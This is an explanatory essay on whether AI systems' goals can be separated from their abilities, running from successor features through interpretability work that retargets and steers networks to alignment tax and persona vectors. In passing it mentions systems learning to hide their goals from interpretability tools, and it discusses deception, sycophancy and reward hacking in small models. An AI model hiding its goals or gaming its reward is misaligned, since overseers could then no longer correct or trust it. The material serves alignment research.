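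shortfall ≤ (2 / (1 − γ)) × (φ_max × distance to the nearest trained goal + ε).

The distance is between the new weights and the closest weights the agent trained on, φ_max is the greatest length of the feature list, and ε is the largest error in the values. For the fuel robot φ_max is 1, so if γ is 0.9 and ε is 0, the limit on the loss is 20 times the distance. The goal (0.1, 1) is 0.1 away from the wood goal, so the robot loses at most 2 points, and no policy could earn more than 10. The goal (−1, 1) is 1 away, so the limit is 20, which guarantees nothing because every possible total for that goal lies between −10 and 10.

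In one experiment, a simulated arm trained to reach four targets also got better at reaching eight others. This is transfer, but the designers had supplied the distance to each of the 12 targets as a feature, so the arm's weights could already represent the eight new goals.

Successor features also depend on the environment staying the same. If a fallen tree blocks the way to the wood, all the stored totals may be wrong, whereas a planner would only need to correct its model. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert and Littman, 2019) notes this limit in the earlier work and studies representations that also carry over when the environment changes.

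### A goal that no weights can express

Suppose the owner of the fuel robot now wants a tidy floor. The robot has two policies with the same totals of (2, 6), but one scatters bark and the other sweeps up. If coal has weight *c* and wood has weight *d*, both policies have value 2*c* + 6*d*. No choice of weights makes the robot prefer the tidy policy, because no feature records the state of the floor.

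The robot can sweep, but it can't be given the goal until its designers add a feature for tidiness and learn the expected total of that feature for every stored policy. Barreto and colleagues observe that their formula can in principle represent any reward, because a designer can always make the reward itself a feature, but this only helps a designer who knows the reward beforehand.

The problem can arise even when the features contain all the relevant information. Touati and colleagues tested agents in a maze with two features, the x and y coordinates, which give the agent's exact position. A weighted sum of x and y can express "go as far north-east as possible" but not "go to the middle", and agents with these features failed to reach their targets.

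### Forward-backward representations

A designer can avoid choosing features by having the system predict its visits to states. In the corridor, a robot on square 3 that keeps moving right will visit square 4 after one step and square 5 after two. With a discount of 0.9, these visits count as 1 and 0.9. The value of moving right is therefore 0.9 if the dock is on square 5 and 1 if it is on square 4. This list of discounted visits, called the successor measure, gives the policy's value under any reward.

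A complete list for every policy, starting point and destination would be far too large for a robot with a camera. Forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, compress it:

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ρ(s′).

M is the discounted number of visits to s′, and ρ(s′) is how often s′ occurs in the training data. The backward network B uses d numbers to represent each state as a destination. The forward network F uses another d numbers to represent where an action leads under the policy labelled z. The label z is also a list of d numbers, and it encodes the policy's goal.

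In training, the system draws many values of z and learns a policy for each one, without receiving any reward from its designers. When the owner supplies a reward function r, the system calculates

z = the average of r(s) B(s) over the data,

and picks the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. This product is the value of the action, because it adds up the predicted visits to each state multiplied by the reward there.

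If the compression were perfect, the chosen policy would be the best one for any reward. But in a world with continuous positions, perfect compression generally requires infinitely many numbers. With a finite d, the guarantee covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the outputs of B, so the system has the same kind of limitation as the fuel robot, except that here training selects the features.

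A few well-chosen features can represent many goals. Touati and colleagues give the example of an agent that can step left or right around a ring of positions. Two features, the sine and cosine of the agent's angle, are enough to send it to any position, even if there are thousands. But suppose the owner puts equally good chargers at opposite points of the ring and wants the robot to go to either. The sines and cosines of opposite points cancel, so the weights come out as (0, 0) and the robot has no goal. It would need more features to represent this ordinary request.

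### Performance on rewards unseen in training

"Zero-shot reinforcement learning" refers to agents that can pursue a new reward with no further training or planning. Touati and colleagues carried out the first systematic tests in 2022, on 13 tasks such as running with a simulated body and reaching points in a maze. The agents learned from recorded movements without rewards, then received each task, usually as 10,000 sample states with their rewards. Forward-backward agents scored 81% as high as agents trained for each task on the same recordings. The best version with successor features scored 74%, and several other versions did much worse. In these small, deterministic environments, one system could therefore come fairly close to matching a set of specialists.

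The humanoid experiments of 2025 were much harder. Tirinzoni and colleagues trained a forward-backward system, Meta Motivo, partly on recordings of human movement and tested it on 45 rewards. It scored 61% as high as agents trained on each reward separately, and a version with more than ten times as many parameters reached 72%. Human judges thought Meta Motivo and the specialists performed the requested actions about equally often, so the gap in reward somewhat overstates the gap in usefulness. Meta Motivo performed poorly on movements unlike those in its recordings, such as movements on the ground. It also sensed only its own body, so users could not give it the goal of moving an object. Later that year, *BFM-Zero* (2025) extended the approach to a real humanoid robot, whose goal could be set as a movement to copy, a pose or a reward without retraining.

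In *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested five kinds of system on nine navigation and manipulation tasks. With the usual method of setting the goal, the forward-backward system succeeded 41% of the time on average, but only 2% of the time when it had to move two cubes. These success rates are not comparable with the 81% above, which is relative to specialists. Of two systems built on the same features, the goal-conditioned one succeeded 38% of the time, and the more flexible one, which accepts any reward, succeeded 31% of the time.

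Much of that difference came from how the researchers turned the reward into weights. The usual method finds the weights that best reproduce the reward across all the sample states. If only a few states have a high reward, the method can fit the many unimportant states well and the important ones badly. Tu and colleagues instead adjusted the weights to keep high-reward states ranked above the rest. Success rose from 31% to 39% in one system and from 33% to 45% in another with the networks unchanged, so the agents already had abilities that went unused with the original weights.

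Adding more features did not solve the problem. In one maze, the usual method succeeded 74% of the time with 50 features and 9% with 500, while the adjusted method stayed at around 80% or above.

The owner must also be able to state the new reward. Bagot (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, points out that the standard methods need a set of states labelled with their rewards. If the reward is a person's approval, the agent has to act and see how the person responds. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) notes that the framework assumes the reward is fully known. The agent converts its evidence into one estimate of the goal and acts as if that estimate were right. This is a drawback for safety, since an agent that has misread a correction should ideally hold back until it learns more.

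### Why a replaceable goal costs more

An agent that must be ready for other goals has to keep knowledge that its present goal doesn't need, and it has to give up shortcuts. If the dock never moves, the corridor robot can replace its map and planner with the rule "move right", but a robot whose dock might move can't. Designers therefore face a trade-off between complete separation and a policy specialised for a single goal. The right balance depends on how many goals the system has to serve and on whether data, memory or computing time is scarcest. If this reasoning is right, nobody should expect powerful systems to have fully separate goals by default, because most developers have little reason to build in flexibility they don't plan to use.

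This argument could be based on the no-free-lunch theorems, which show, roughly, that if every possible problem is equally likely, all learning methods do equally well on average on cases they haven't seen. A method that does better on some problems must therefore do worse on others. Suppose an agent knows the rewards on four squares and has to guess whether the reward on the fifth is 0 or 1. Half of all possible reward functions put a 0 there and half put a 1, so no rule for guessing beats 50% across all of them.

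The theorems establish that a learner needs assumptions about its problems, but they don't show that making goals replaceable must reduce performance or require many more resources. The goals people care about are very different from a random sample of all reward functions, most of which would scatter rewards over the world at random. An agent with a new goal also doesn't have to guess what it is, because its owner supplies it, and the workings of the world stay the same. A planner with a perfect model and unlimited time would choose the best actions for every goal. Touati and colleagues make a similar point about memory, noting that if practicality didn't matter, a designer could list all rewards to some level of precision and learn a policy for each. Flexibility therefore need not reduce performance if resources are unlimited, but the theorems don't quantify the resources it takes.

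*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that explores an environment with S states before it learns its reward. To guarantee a nearly optimal policy for any reward, this agent needs about S times as much experience as one that knows its reward from the start. Roughly, this is because it has to estimate the chance of each possible next state, while an agent with one goal only has to estimate the average value of what follows each action. A value-equivalent model relies on the same simplification.

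The extra factor of S applies when the agent must be ready for any reward in an environment with no helpful structure. If the agent will face one of N possible rewards, it can manage with far less data. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an earlier algorithm whose need for data grows only with the logarithm of N, so going from a thousand possible goals to a million only doubles it. The extra factor of S returns only when N is enormous. For instance, ten possible levels of reward in each of S states give 10^S reward functions, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to S.

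Structure in the environment also helps. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) considers environments in which d features describe all transitions linearly. The amount of data needed in these environments grows with d² whether or not the agent knows its reward while exploring, so the extra factor disappears. All of these results cover only the amount of data, so an agent may still need more memory or planning time.

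### Does broad training lower the price?

Broad training should need fewer extra resources for each additional goal when goals share subtasks. A robot that has learned to walk for one purpose needn't learn to walk again for another, and the same two features on the ring work for thousands of destinations. The simulated arm that improved on targets it had never practised is direct evidence that goals can share learning. Meta Motivo's improvement with size is weaker evidence, because Tirinzoni and colleagues did not also give the specialists larger networks.

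But breadth has to be of the right kind. Forward-backward systems get worse when their data are scarce or lack variety, according to *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The choice of practice goals also matters, and most zero-shot systems draw them at random. In *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) derived them from the recorded behaviour instead, which improved performance by an average of 20%. The gain came from concentrating practice on goals that resembled what agents in that environment did.

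Designers can also settle for a system that is easy to retrain rather than one that needs no retraining. Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025), in *TD-JEPA*, trained agents without rewards on data for 65 tasks, then used what the agents had learned to start ordinary reinforcement learning. This gave better results than switching the goal without further training or learning from scratch. Much of the benefit of broad training may therefore survive even when the system can't accept a new goal directly.

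The difficulty for safety is that developers usually need to correct a system's goal because of something they failed to foresee. Changing the goal may take almost no work if the new one resembles those the system was trained on, but developers will have to repeat some of the training if it concerns something nobody recorded as a feature, such as the tidy floor.

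## Can the goal of an already trained network be found and replaced?

The designs in the previous section have a built-in place for new goals, but most trained networks don't. Developers who want such a network to pursue a different goal can train it further, or they might look inside it for whatever acts as its goal and overwrite that directly. If this worked, everything else the network had learned would stay intact.

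### The "Just Retarget the Search" proposal

Wentworth (2022) proposed an influential version of this idea in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a trained network represent and do. Wentworth noticed that people often describe a complicated safety scheme and then add that it would work better with good interpretability tools. He argued that if the tools were good enough, developers could skip the scheme and set the system's goal directly.

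The proposal assumes that the network already contains both a concept that matches what the developers want the system to pursue, such as "what the user intends", and a general-purpose search process, meaning a planner that emerged in training and can work towards many different goals. For the first assumption, Wentworth relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds roughly that different learning systems tend to arrive at similar concepts because the world makes those concepts useful.

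The developers then take three steps:

1. They find the internal concept that corresponds to the goal they want.
2. They find the search process, including the input that determines what it is searching for.
3. They overwrite that input so that it points to the concept from step 1.

Suppose a kitchen robot has learned to search for plans that make the kitchen look clean to its camera, and has also learned a concept of what its owner wants. The developers would replace the search's goal, a kitchen that looks clean, with the concept of what the owner wants. The robot would then be like the corridor robot with a planner, except that nobody designed its planner or its scoring rule.

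Wentworth expects the first step to be more like writing a description in the network's own vocabulary than picking a concept from a list. He guesses that "user intention" would be easier to describe this way than "human values". Developers would probably have to retarget the system repeatedly during training, starting when its search was only partly formed, so that it never became capable while it had a bad goal. If they waited, the system might learn to hide its goal from their tools.

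*The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) raises the concern that even if the network has a concept close to the one developers want, that concept could be very fuzzy, because training made it only as precise as the training objective required. The robot that ignored the colour of the boxes is an extreme case. A planner that aimed at a fuzzy concept might pursue something its developers would not recognise as their goal.

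Wentworth claims that the proposal would solve the inner alignment problem, where a system learns a different goal from the one its training was meant to instil. Developers would still have to choose a good target, and he does not consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He adds that a system without a retargetable search might not be very dangerous. That depends on whether dangerous intelligence needs such a search, which is one of the points his critics dispute.

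### Why training might produce a general-purpose search

In a follow-up a few days later, Wentworth defined general-purpose search as a process that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that does well by that goal. Many readers had taken "search" to mean generating lots of complete plans and discarding the bad ones, which is far too slow in a complicated world. A person who needs groceries looks for a free hour in her calendar, picks a shop near where she will be then, and fills in the details later, without comparing thousands of possible trips.

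His argument that training will produce such a process starts from the claim that training favors compact solutions. If a solution needs only some of a network's parameters, the others can take almost any value without spoiling it, so more parameter settings produce a compact solution and training is more likely to find one. A network that faces many kinds of problems could store a separate method for each, but one general method would use fewer parameters.

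Search also benefits from calling itself on smaller problems. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route finder can first look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento. It can use the same procedure for both only if the procedure accepts different destinations. On this view, a good planner has to be retargetable to pursue even one ambitious goal.

The argument from compactness depends on how varied the training problems are. If a single rule such as "move right" solves them all, that rule is more compact than any search procedure. General-purpose search becomes likely only when the problems are so varied that a list of special rules would be longer than the search procedure.

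### The dispute over heuristics

Practical search methods rely on heuristics, which are rules of thumb about where to look first. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, argued in the comments on the proposal that changing a system's goal would often mean changing its heuristics too. He took the example of A*, a standard method for finding routes. A* explores squares in order of

steps taken so far + estimated steps remaining,

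and the estimate is the heuristic.

Suppose the corridor robot is on square 3, its dock is on square 5, and it has memorised the number of steps from each square to the dock. The owner moves the dock to square 1 and updates the goal but not the memorised numbers. Square 4 scores 1 + 1 = 2 and square 2 scores 1 + 3 = 4, so the search goes right, reaches the end of the corridor, and only then tries the left. This wastes little time in a corridor, but in a city the search might cover most of the map first. The search could also return a longer route than necessary, because A* guarantees the shortest route only if its estimates never exceed the true distances.

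Wentworth replied that a system can generate its heuristics from the goal. One way is to ignore some of the constraints and solve the easier problem that remains. In a maze without walls, the shortest route is a straight line, so the straight-line distance to the goal is a useful estimate of the remaining route in the real maze. If the corridor robot calculates this distance each time, then after the dock moves, square 2 scores 1 + 1 = 2 and square 4 scores 1 + 3 = 4, so the search goes left immediately. Wentworth also thinks that good heuristics usually depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, a busy person should look for a free hour first, whether she is planning a meeting or a trip to the cinema.

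The examples show that both kinds of heuristic are possible, so the disagreement is about which kind training will favour. Shah asked why training would keep a search general if it only ever served one goal, when goal-specific shortcuts would make it faster. This point seems strong for narrow training but weaker for systems that handle thousands of different tasks.

Shah's other objection is that most of the intelligence would lie in whatever proposes the plans that a search compares. A system that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot consider 10¹⁰⁰ plans, so it might consider ten, or a million. If a kitchen robot proposes ten ways of cleaning and its developers change the scoring rule to favour a good dinner, it will choose the cleaning plan that happens to come closest to making dinner. MuZero's search depended on its learned policy in much the same way.

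Wentworth answered that the proposing is itself largely search on smaller problems. He imagined a system that calls the same search process repeatedly, for instance to find the mop while planning to clean the floor. Developers would overwrite only the goal of the outermost call, and the system would still set its own subgoals. Shah accepted that a trained system could have this structure and saw no strong reason why retargeting it would fail, but he expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training tasks, with search in a minor role.

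Shah and Wentworth also disagreed about whether an adult human could be retargeted. Shah doubted it, even with complete knowledge of the brain and the power to edit it. Wentworth thought it would basically work, though the resulting person would pursue their one target with inhuman single-mindedness. As evidence, he listed the jobs a colleague had taken on, such as housing 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad. But the colleague presumably did them all for much the same underlying reasons. The list shows that people can take on almost any subgoal, but it is weaker evidence that someone could replace what they ultimately care about.

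Another commenter used the chess program Stockfish to argue that retargeted systems would be uncompetitive. Stockfish combines search with heuristics that are useful only for winning. If someone gave it a goal about its number of pawns instead, those heuristics would no longer help, and neither would its tables of perfect play for positions with few pieces. Finding equally good heuristics for the new goal would probably take a separate learning process. One reply was that a general system might pursue human values inefficiently but still well enough, if developers retargeted all the relevant systems. The commenter thought that even moderate competition would be a problem, because the gap in efficiency could be as large as the one between an obsolete learning method and a modern one.

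Shah also preferred safety schemes that get some benefit from weak interpretability tools. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue against each other, and one could point to signs that the other was thinking about making pathogens. Tools that can find such signs but can't locate the search don't help with retargeting it.

### What counts as replacing a goal

Experimenters have since edited several small networks, with results that are easy to overstate. An edit can make a network favour one of several goals it already has. It can strengthen a habit, so that the network more often does something it could already do. Or it can install an arbitrary new goal that the network never pursued in training, and rely on the network's existing abilities to find a way to achieve it.

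Wentworth's proposal requires installing arbitrary goals, unless developers want a goal the network already pursues. A simple test may not distinguish the three kinds of edit, because all three could produce the same behaviour. If a robot starts to fetch coal after an edit, the edit may have strengthened an existing habit of picking up coal, or the robot may be planning how to get coal. Only the planning robot would look for a new route if someone blocked the usual one.

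### Moving the cheese in a maze-solving network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran the clearest early experiment, reported in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They studied a 3.5-million-parameter network that other researchers had trained to find a piece of cheese in random mazes. In training, the cheese was always within a 5 × 5 area in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

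The network's choice between the cheese and the corner wasn't random. Mini and colleagues took about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two diverged, and tried to predict the choice from three distances. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The network was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even if the number of steps to reach it was the same. The network seemed to have at least two goals, and the situation affected which one it followed.

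The researchers then looked at the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing an image. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly maps the maze. In 11 of these channels, high activations marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers replaced the activations in those 11 channels with ones recorded in other mazes. The network's preferred move where the two routes diverged changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

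They could also steer the network by setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to +5.5. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square of the maze in turn, and calculated an average probability per step that the network would take the direct route there. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, this was 0.647 for an edit to one channel and 0.695 for an edit to all 11. Even at 0.695 per step, the network would follow a ten-step route without error only 3% of the time, although it could still arrive after a detour.

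Squares far from the usual route to the corner were harder to target, and the researchers could not send the network wherever they liked. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any of their edits, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found. Step 2 of Wentworth's proposal could run into the same problem, because the representation of a goal may be spread across several parts of a network, and developers who overwrite only some of them will get only partial control.

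The edits to the cheese channels seem closer to changing what the network perceives than to changing its goals, although Mini and colleagues describe the goals as retargetable. They compared the activations with and without cheese in a maze, and subtracted the difference as the network moved. The network became much less likely to go to the cheese, and in many mazes it acted as if the cheese were hidden. The same subtraction worked in another maze only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, which suggests that it removed the sight of cheese in one place but not the general desire for cheese. Setting an activation to +5.5 would then be like showing the network a false piece of cheese. The owner of the corridor robot could similarly send it to square 1 by making it believe the dock was there, but could not make it avoid docks this way.

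Another edit came closer to changing the balance between the two goals. It used the difference in activations between the original maze and one with an open path further into the top right corner. Adding this difference made the network more likely to go to the corner, and the edit could be combined with the subtraction that hid the cheese. But subtracting the difference did not make the network avoid the corner, and adding the cheese difference did not make it more likely to go to the cheese. So the experiment shows that an edit can shift a network between goals it has already learned, though only in some directions.

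### Sokoban networks that learned to plan

The maze network gives little evidence about search, since nobody showed that it plans. Better evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around walls onto target squares. A box pushed into a corner stays there, so one move can make the puzzle unsolvable, and a good player has to plan ahead.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network that had learned Sokoban by trial and error on an 8 × 8 grid with four boxes. Its designers had given it no explicit world model or planner. The researchers used linear probes, simple formulas that predict a particular fact from a network's activations. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box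 off it. These predictions were far more accurate than those of probes given only the puzzle itself, so the network had computed something about its own future moves.

Together, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network extended the routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and worked on several at once. It sometimes began with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps, its plans improved during the wait.

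To test whether the plans controlled behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed puzzles with a short and a long solution, and edited the network's activations to favour the long one. In 200 puzzles, the edits were meant to make the agent itself take the longer path. In another 200, they were meant to make it push a box along the longer path. The table gives the success rates for edits at each of the network's three layers, with random edits of similar size for comparison.

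| Layer edited | Agent takes longer path | Same, random edit | Box takes longer path | Same, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Other work on Sokoban networks supports this account. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) found an internal plan that predicted a network's actions about 50 steps ahead, and extended the network to much larger puzzles than those in its training. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) worked out part of the mechanism. Certain channels store the direction in which a box will move from each square, and the connections between these channels encode how each move changes a box's position. The network had therefore learned part of a world model and a way to plan with it.

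These results support part of Wentworth's second assumption, that training can produce search without anyone designing it. They don't show that the search is general-purpose. The goal in Sokoban is always to get boxes onto targets, so training never required a search that accepts other kinds of goal. Bush and colleagues changed the route but not the goal, since a successful edit still ended with every box on a target.

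This is why Sokoban is a poor test of retargeting. An experimenter could perhaps make the network treat an ordinary square as a target, but that would resemble the false piece of cheese. To pursue a different kind of goal, such as leaving as many squares as possible out of reach, the network would need a different rule for when a plan succeeds. Having learned to plan backward from target squares might not help at all. In that respect, the Sokoban planner fits Shah's expectation of a search tuned to its own task.

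### Transplanting weights in Craftax

Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, is a better test because it involves many tasks. Players gather materials, make tools, fight monsters and find food, earning rewards for increasingly difficult achievements. *Searching for Goals* (2025) describes an attempt to retarget a Craftax agent that had about 5 million parameters and had been trained for a billion steps. The researcher hoped that such a varied game would encourage long-range planning that could serve different goals.

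The researcher first tried to find the agent's current goal in its activations. Linear probes on the activations predicted several likely subgoals accurately, but so did probes given only the game. Editing the activations based on the probes' results did not make the agent pursue other goals. The researcher concluded that the agent does not explicitly represent these goals.

The comparison between probes only weakly supports that conclusion. In Craftax, the agent's surroundings and inventory often make it obvious what it should do next, so a probe that sees the game would do well whether or not the agent also represented a goal. In Sokoban, the probes that saw only the puzzle did badly, so the better results from probes of the network's activations were informative. The failed edits are stronger evidence, but they cover only the subgoals the researcher thought of and only representations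 that a linear probe can find.

In the second attempt, the researcher looked at the agent's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Unlike activations, weights don't change with every image. The researcher fine-tuned copies of the agent for 50 million steps, each with a different reward, such as one given only for killing cows. A penalty kept the total change in the weights small. They then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent and measured its reward over 1,000 games.

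Other copies of the agent learned to make torches or build bridges across water. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, from the fine-tuned agents was enough for the original agent to do as well as they did at their tasks. This suggests that these changes of behaviour need not disturb most of the network. However, the number of weights may be small partly because of the penalty, which discouraged spreading the change more widely during training.

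The experiment does not show that 500 weights contained the agent's goal. Most of the new rewards were for things the agent already did, because the normal game rewards them the first time a player achieves them. The researcher suspects that fine-tuning strengthened existing reflexes, such as attacking a nearby cow, and found no sign of long-term planning that could serve a new goal. Each task also seemed to have its own set of weights. If the agent had one planner with a replaceable goal, we would expect a place, shared across tasks, where the goal could be changed.

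The method also depends on fine-tuning to find the weights. Fine-tuning took only 5% as many steps as the original training, but it still required a reward for the new task and enough practice for the agent to learn from it. Transplanting the weights afterwards helps show where the change occurred, but it doesn't let anyone write a new goal directly into the network, which is what Wentworth proposed.

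### Installing an arbitrary new goal

None of these experiments installed an arbitrary new goal. A convincing demonstration would use a goal that the agent had never pursued but had the skills to achieve. Making the Craftax agent kill more cows does not meet this standard. The agent can find cows and place stones, though, so an experimenter might try to make it build a stone pen around a cow. If an edit led the agent to build the pen without further training, and to adapt when the cow moved or the stones ran out, that would be good evidence that its abilities can serve a goal they did not develop to serve.

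It is unclear how far these failures will carry over to larger systems. The maze and Craftax networks have only a few million parameters, and each learned from one game. If Wentworth's argument from compactness is right, general-purpose search should appear mainly in systems that face a much greater variety of problems. That variety might also give a system more ways to represent each goal, which would make it harder to find every representation.

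The Craftax researcher suggests that agents based on language models could be easier to retarget, because their training text may have taught them about almost any goal a developer would want. Developers could then select a goal the system already represents instead of building one. But a system can have a concept of a goal without pursuing it. Developers would still need to find a search process that could take the concept as its goal, and researchers have not found one in the maze, Sokoban and Craftax experiments.

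## In language models, do abilities and motives change separately?

A language model acquires most of its abilities in pre-training, before its developers reinforce any particular goal. To predict the text of a sales pitch, a legal brief and a villain's speech, it has to learn something about what each speaker wants and how they try to get it. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) explains that models pick up patterns of behaviour as well as facts, so they can act like different "personas", or types of people. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller or narrower set of data or tasks, until it usually acts like a helpful and honest assistant.

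Unlike the corridor robot, a pre-trained language model already has knowledge that would serve many goals, so developers might be able to change either its motives or its abilities without changing the other. A motive here is whatever makes a system favour some outcomes or kinds of conduct over others, whether or not the system has feelings. Researchers have tried changing models' motives to see if their abilities suffer, and have also trained models in narrow habits to see if their motives shift.

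### What alignment training costs

Alignment training is fine-tuning meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, for example by refusing to help with crimes. If this training also makes the model less capable, people call the loss an alignment tax. Askell and colleagues first studied this tax in 2021, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

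*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits Lin and colleagues with the first comprehensive study of how reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, affects the model's abilities. This training made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions. The best remedy they tried was model merging, which combines a model's weights from before and after the training. It reduced the loss but did not remove it.

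The loss can be much larger in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one such model, s1.1-32B, with five passes through a set of 1,000 harmful requests and refusals. In one version of the data, each refusal followed a short, fixed piece of reasoning, and in the other it followed long reasoning specific to the request. They then tested the model on mathematics and science problems and counted how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 new requests.

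| Stage | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After refusals with short reasoning | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After refusals with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals made the model almost harmless, but reduced the number of competition problems it solved from 12 to 4 out of 30, which was worse than before it learned to reason at length.

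Much of this loss may have come from the form of the training data. The model was trained on thousands of examples of brief reasoning in the same words. If it also reasoned this way in mathematics, it would do badly whatever its attitude to crime. Training a control model on harmless questions with equally short reasoning would show how much this mattered. Short reasoning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because *Mitigating Safety Tax* also cites a study in which shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and ability.

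Huang and colleagues also found clearer evidence that training can damage abilities without improving motives. They trained a second model, LIMO32B, on the refusals with long reasoning. Its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. Safer motives can't explain the lost accuracy, since the model did not become safer. A third model trained on the same data lost only one point of accuracy, perhaps because a related model had written the data in a way closer to the third model's own reasoning. But the third model's rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

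*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax on reasoning in terms of

Δ = reasoning performance after safety training − reasoning performance before it.

If Δ is negative, the tax is the size of the drop. For s1.1-32B with long refusals, Δ is 56.3 − 63.4 = −7.1 points. The definition attributes the whole drop to safety training, whether safer motives require it or a gentler method could avoid it. *Mitigating Safety Tax* lists a method that freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning and trains the rest to produce refusals. The better such methods work, the less reason there is to think that reasoning and refusal depend on the same parts of the model.

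### Ten alignment failures in small models

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a broader test, in which AI agents powered by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of failure in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). The agents proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and used the scores to design the next one. For every kind of failure, the model trained with the leading method also scored better than the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

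Chen and colleagues tested for loss of ability using 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 prompts with instructions that a program can check. The detailed results are more mixed than Anthropic's announcement, which said the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". Knowledge scores stayed level or rose with eight of the ten fixes. Mathematics scores stayed level or rose with seven, but fell by 10 points with the fix for reward hacking. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten fixes, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them.

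None of the drops in instruction-following is conclusive by itself, because each was within its margin of error. But the test could detect only large losses. A method failed only if the new model's entire 95% confidence interval was below the old model's, which would generally require a drop of 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that passing this test rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged.

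All ten scores are also unlikely to have fallen by chance. If the fixes had no effect on instruction-following, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and ten independent scores would all fall about once in a thousand times. These scores were not independent, because the researchers used only five base models and the same 200 prompts, so an unusually high starting score could account for several of the drops, but a modest loss still seems likely. The agents were also competing on safety scores alone, so they gained nothing by preserving more ability than the test required.

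Forgetting may explain part of the loss. One agent, summarising earlier research, wrote that models lose general abilities when training moves them far from their original distribution of answers. It recommended training on the model's own output, which about three quarters of the agents' methods used.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a somewhat weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, could align an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet produced about 2,400 training examples, which raised the early version's score in simulated conversations to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. A small amount of data can therefore change the motives of a very capable model. But Sonnet had to work on all ten failures together, because fixing one can make another worse. Motives may be less separate from one another than from mathematics or general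 knowledge.

### Persona vectors

Fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model, so it is hard to tell which change caused a loss. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a more precise tool, the persona vector, which is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that their method can find this direction automatically from a plain-language description of the trait.

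For the trait "evil", the method compares the model's activations when its instructions tell it to be evil with its activations when they tell it to be kind, as Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, describe. The vector is

v = average activations with evil instructions − average activations with kind instructions.

Suppose a model had only two activations, and they averaged (3, 1) with evil instructions and (1, 1) with kind ones. The persona vector would be (2, 0), because only the first activation differs between the two. To steer the model, an operator adds a multiple of the vector to the activations h while the model is writing:

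new h = h + αv.

A positive α makes the model show more of the trait, and a negative α makes it show less. The weights stay the same, so the operator can undo the change at any time. The operator can also use the vector to monitor the trait, since activations that move in its direction suggest that the trait is getting stronger. Other researchers made two vectors for each of the "Big Five" personality traits, one for each extreme, and found that they could combine the vectors.

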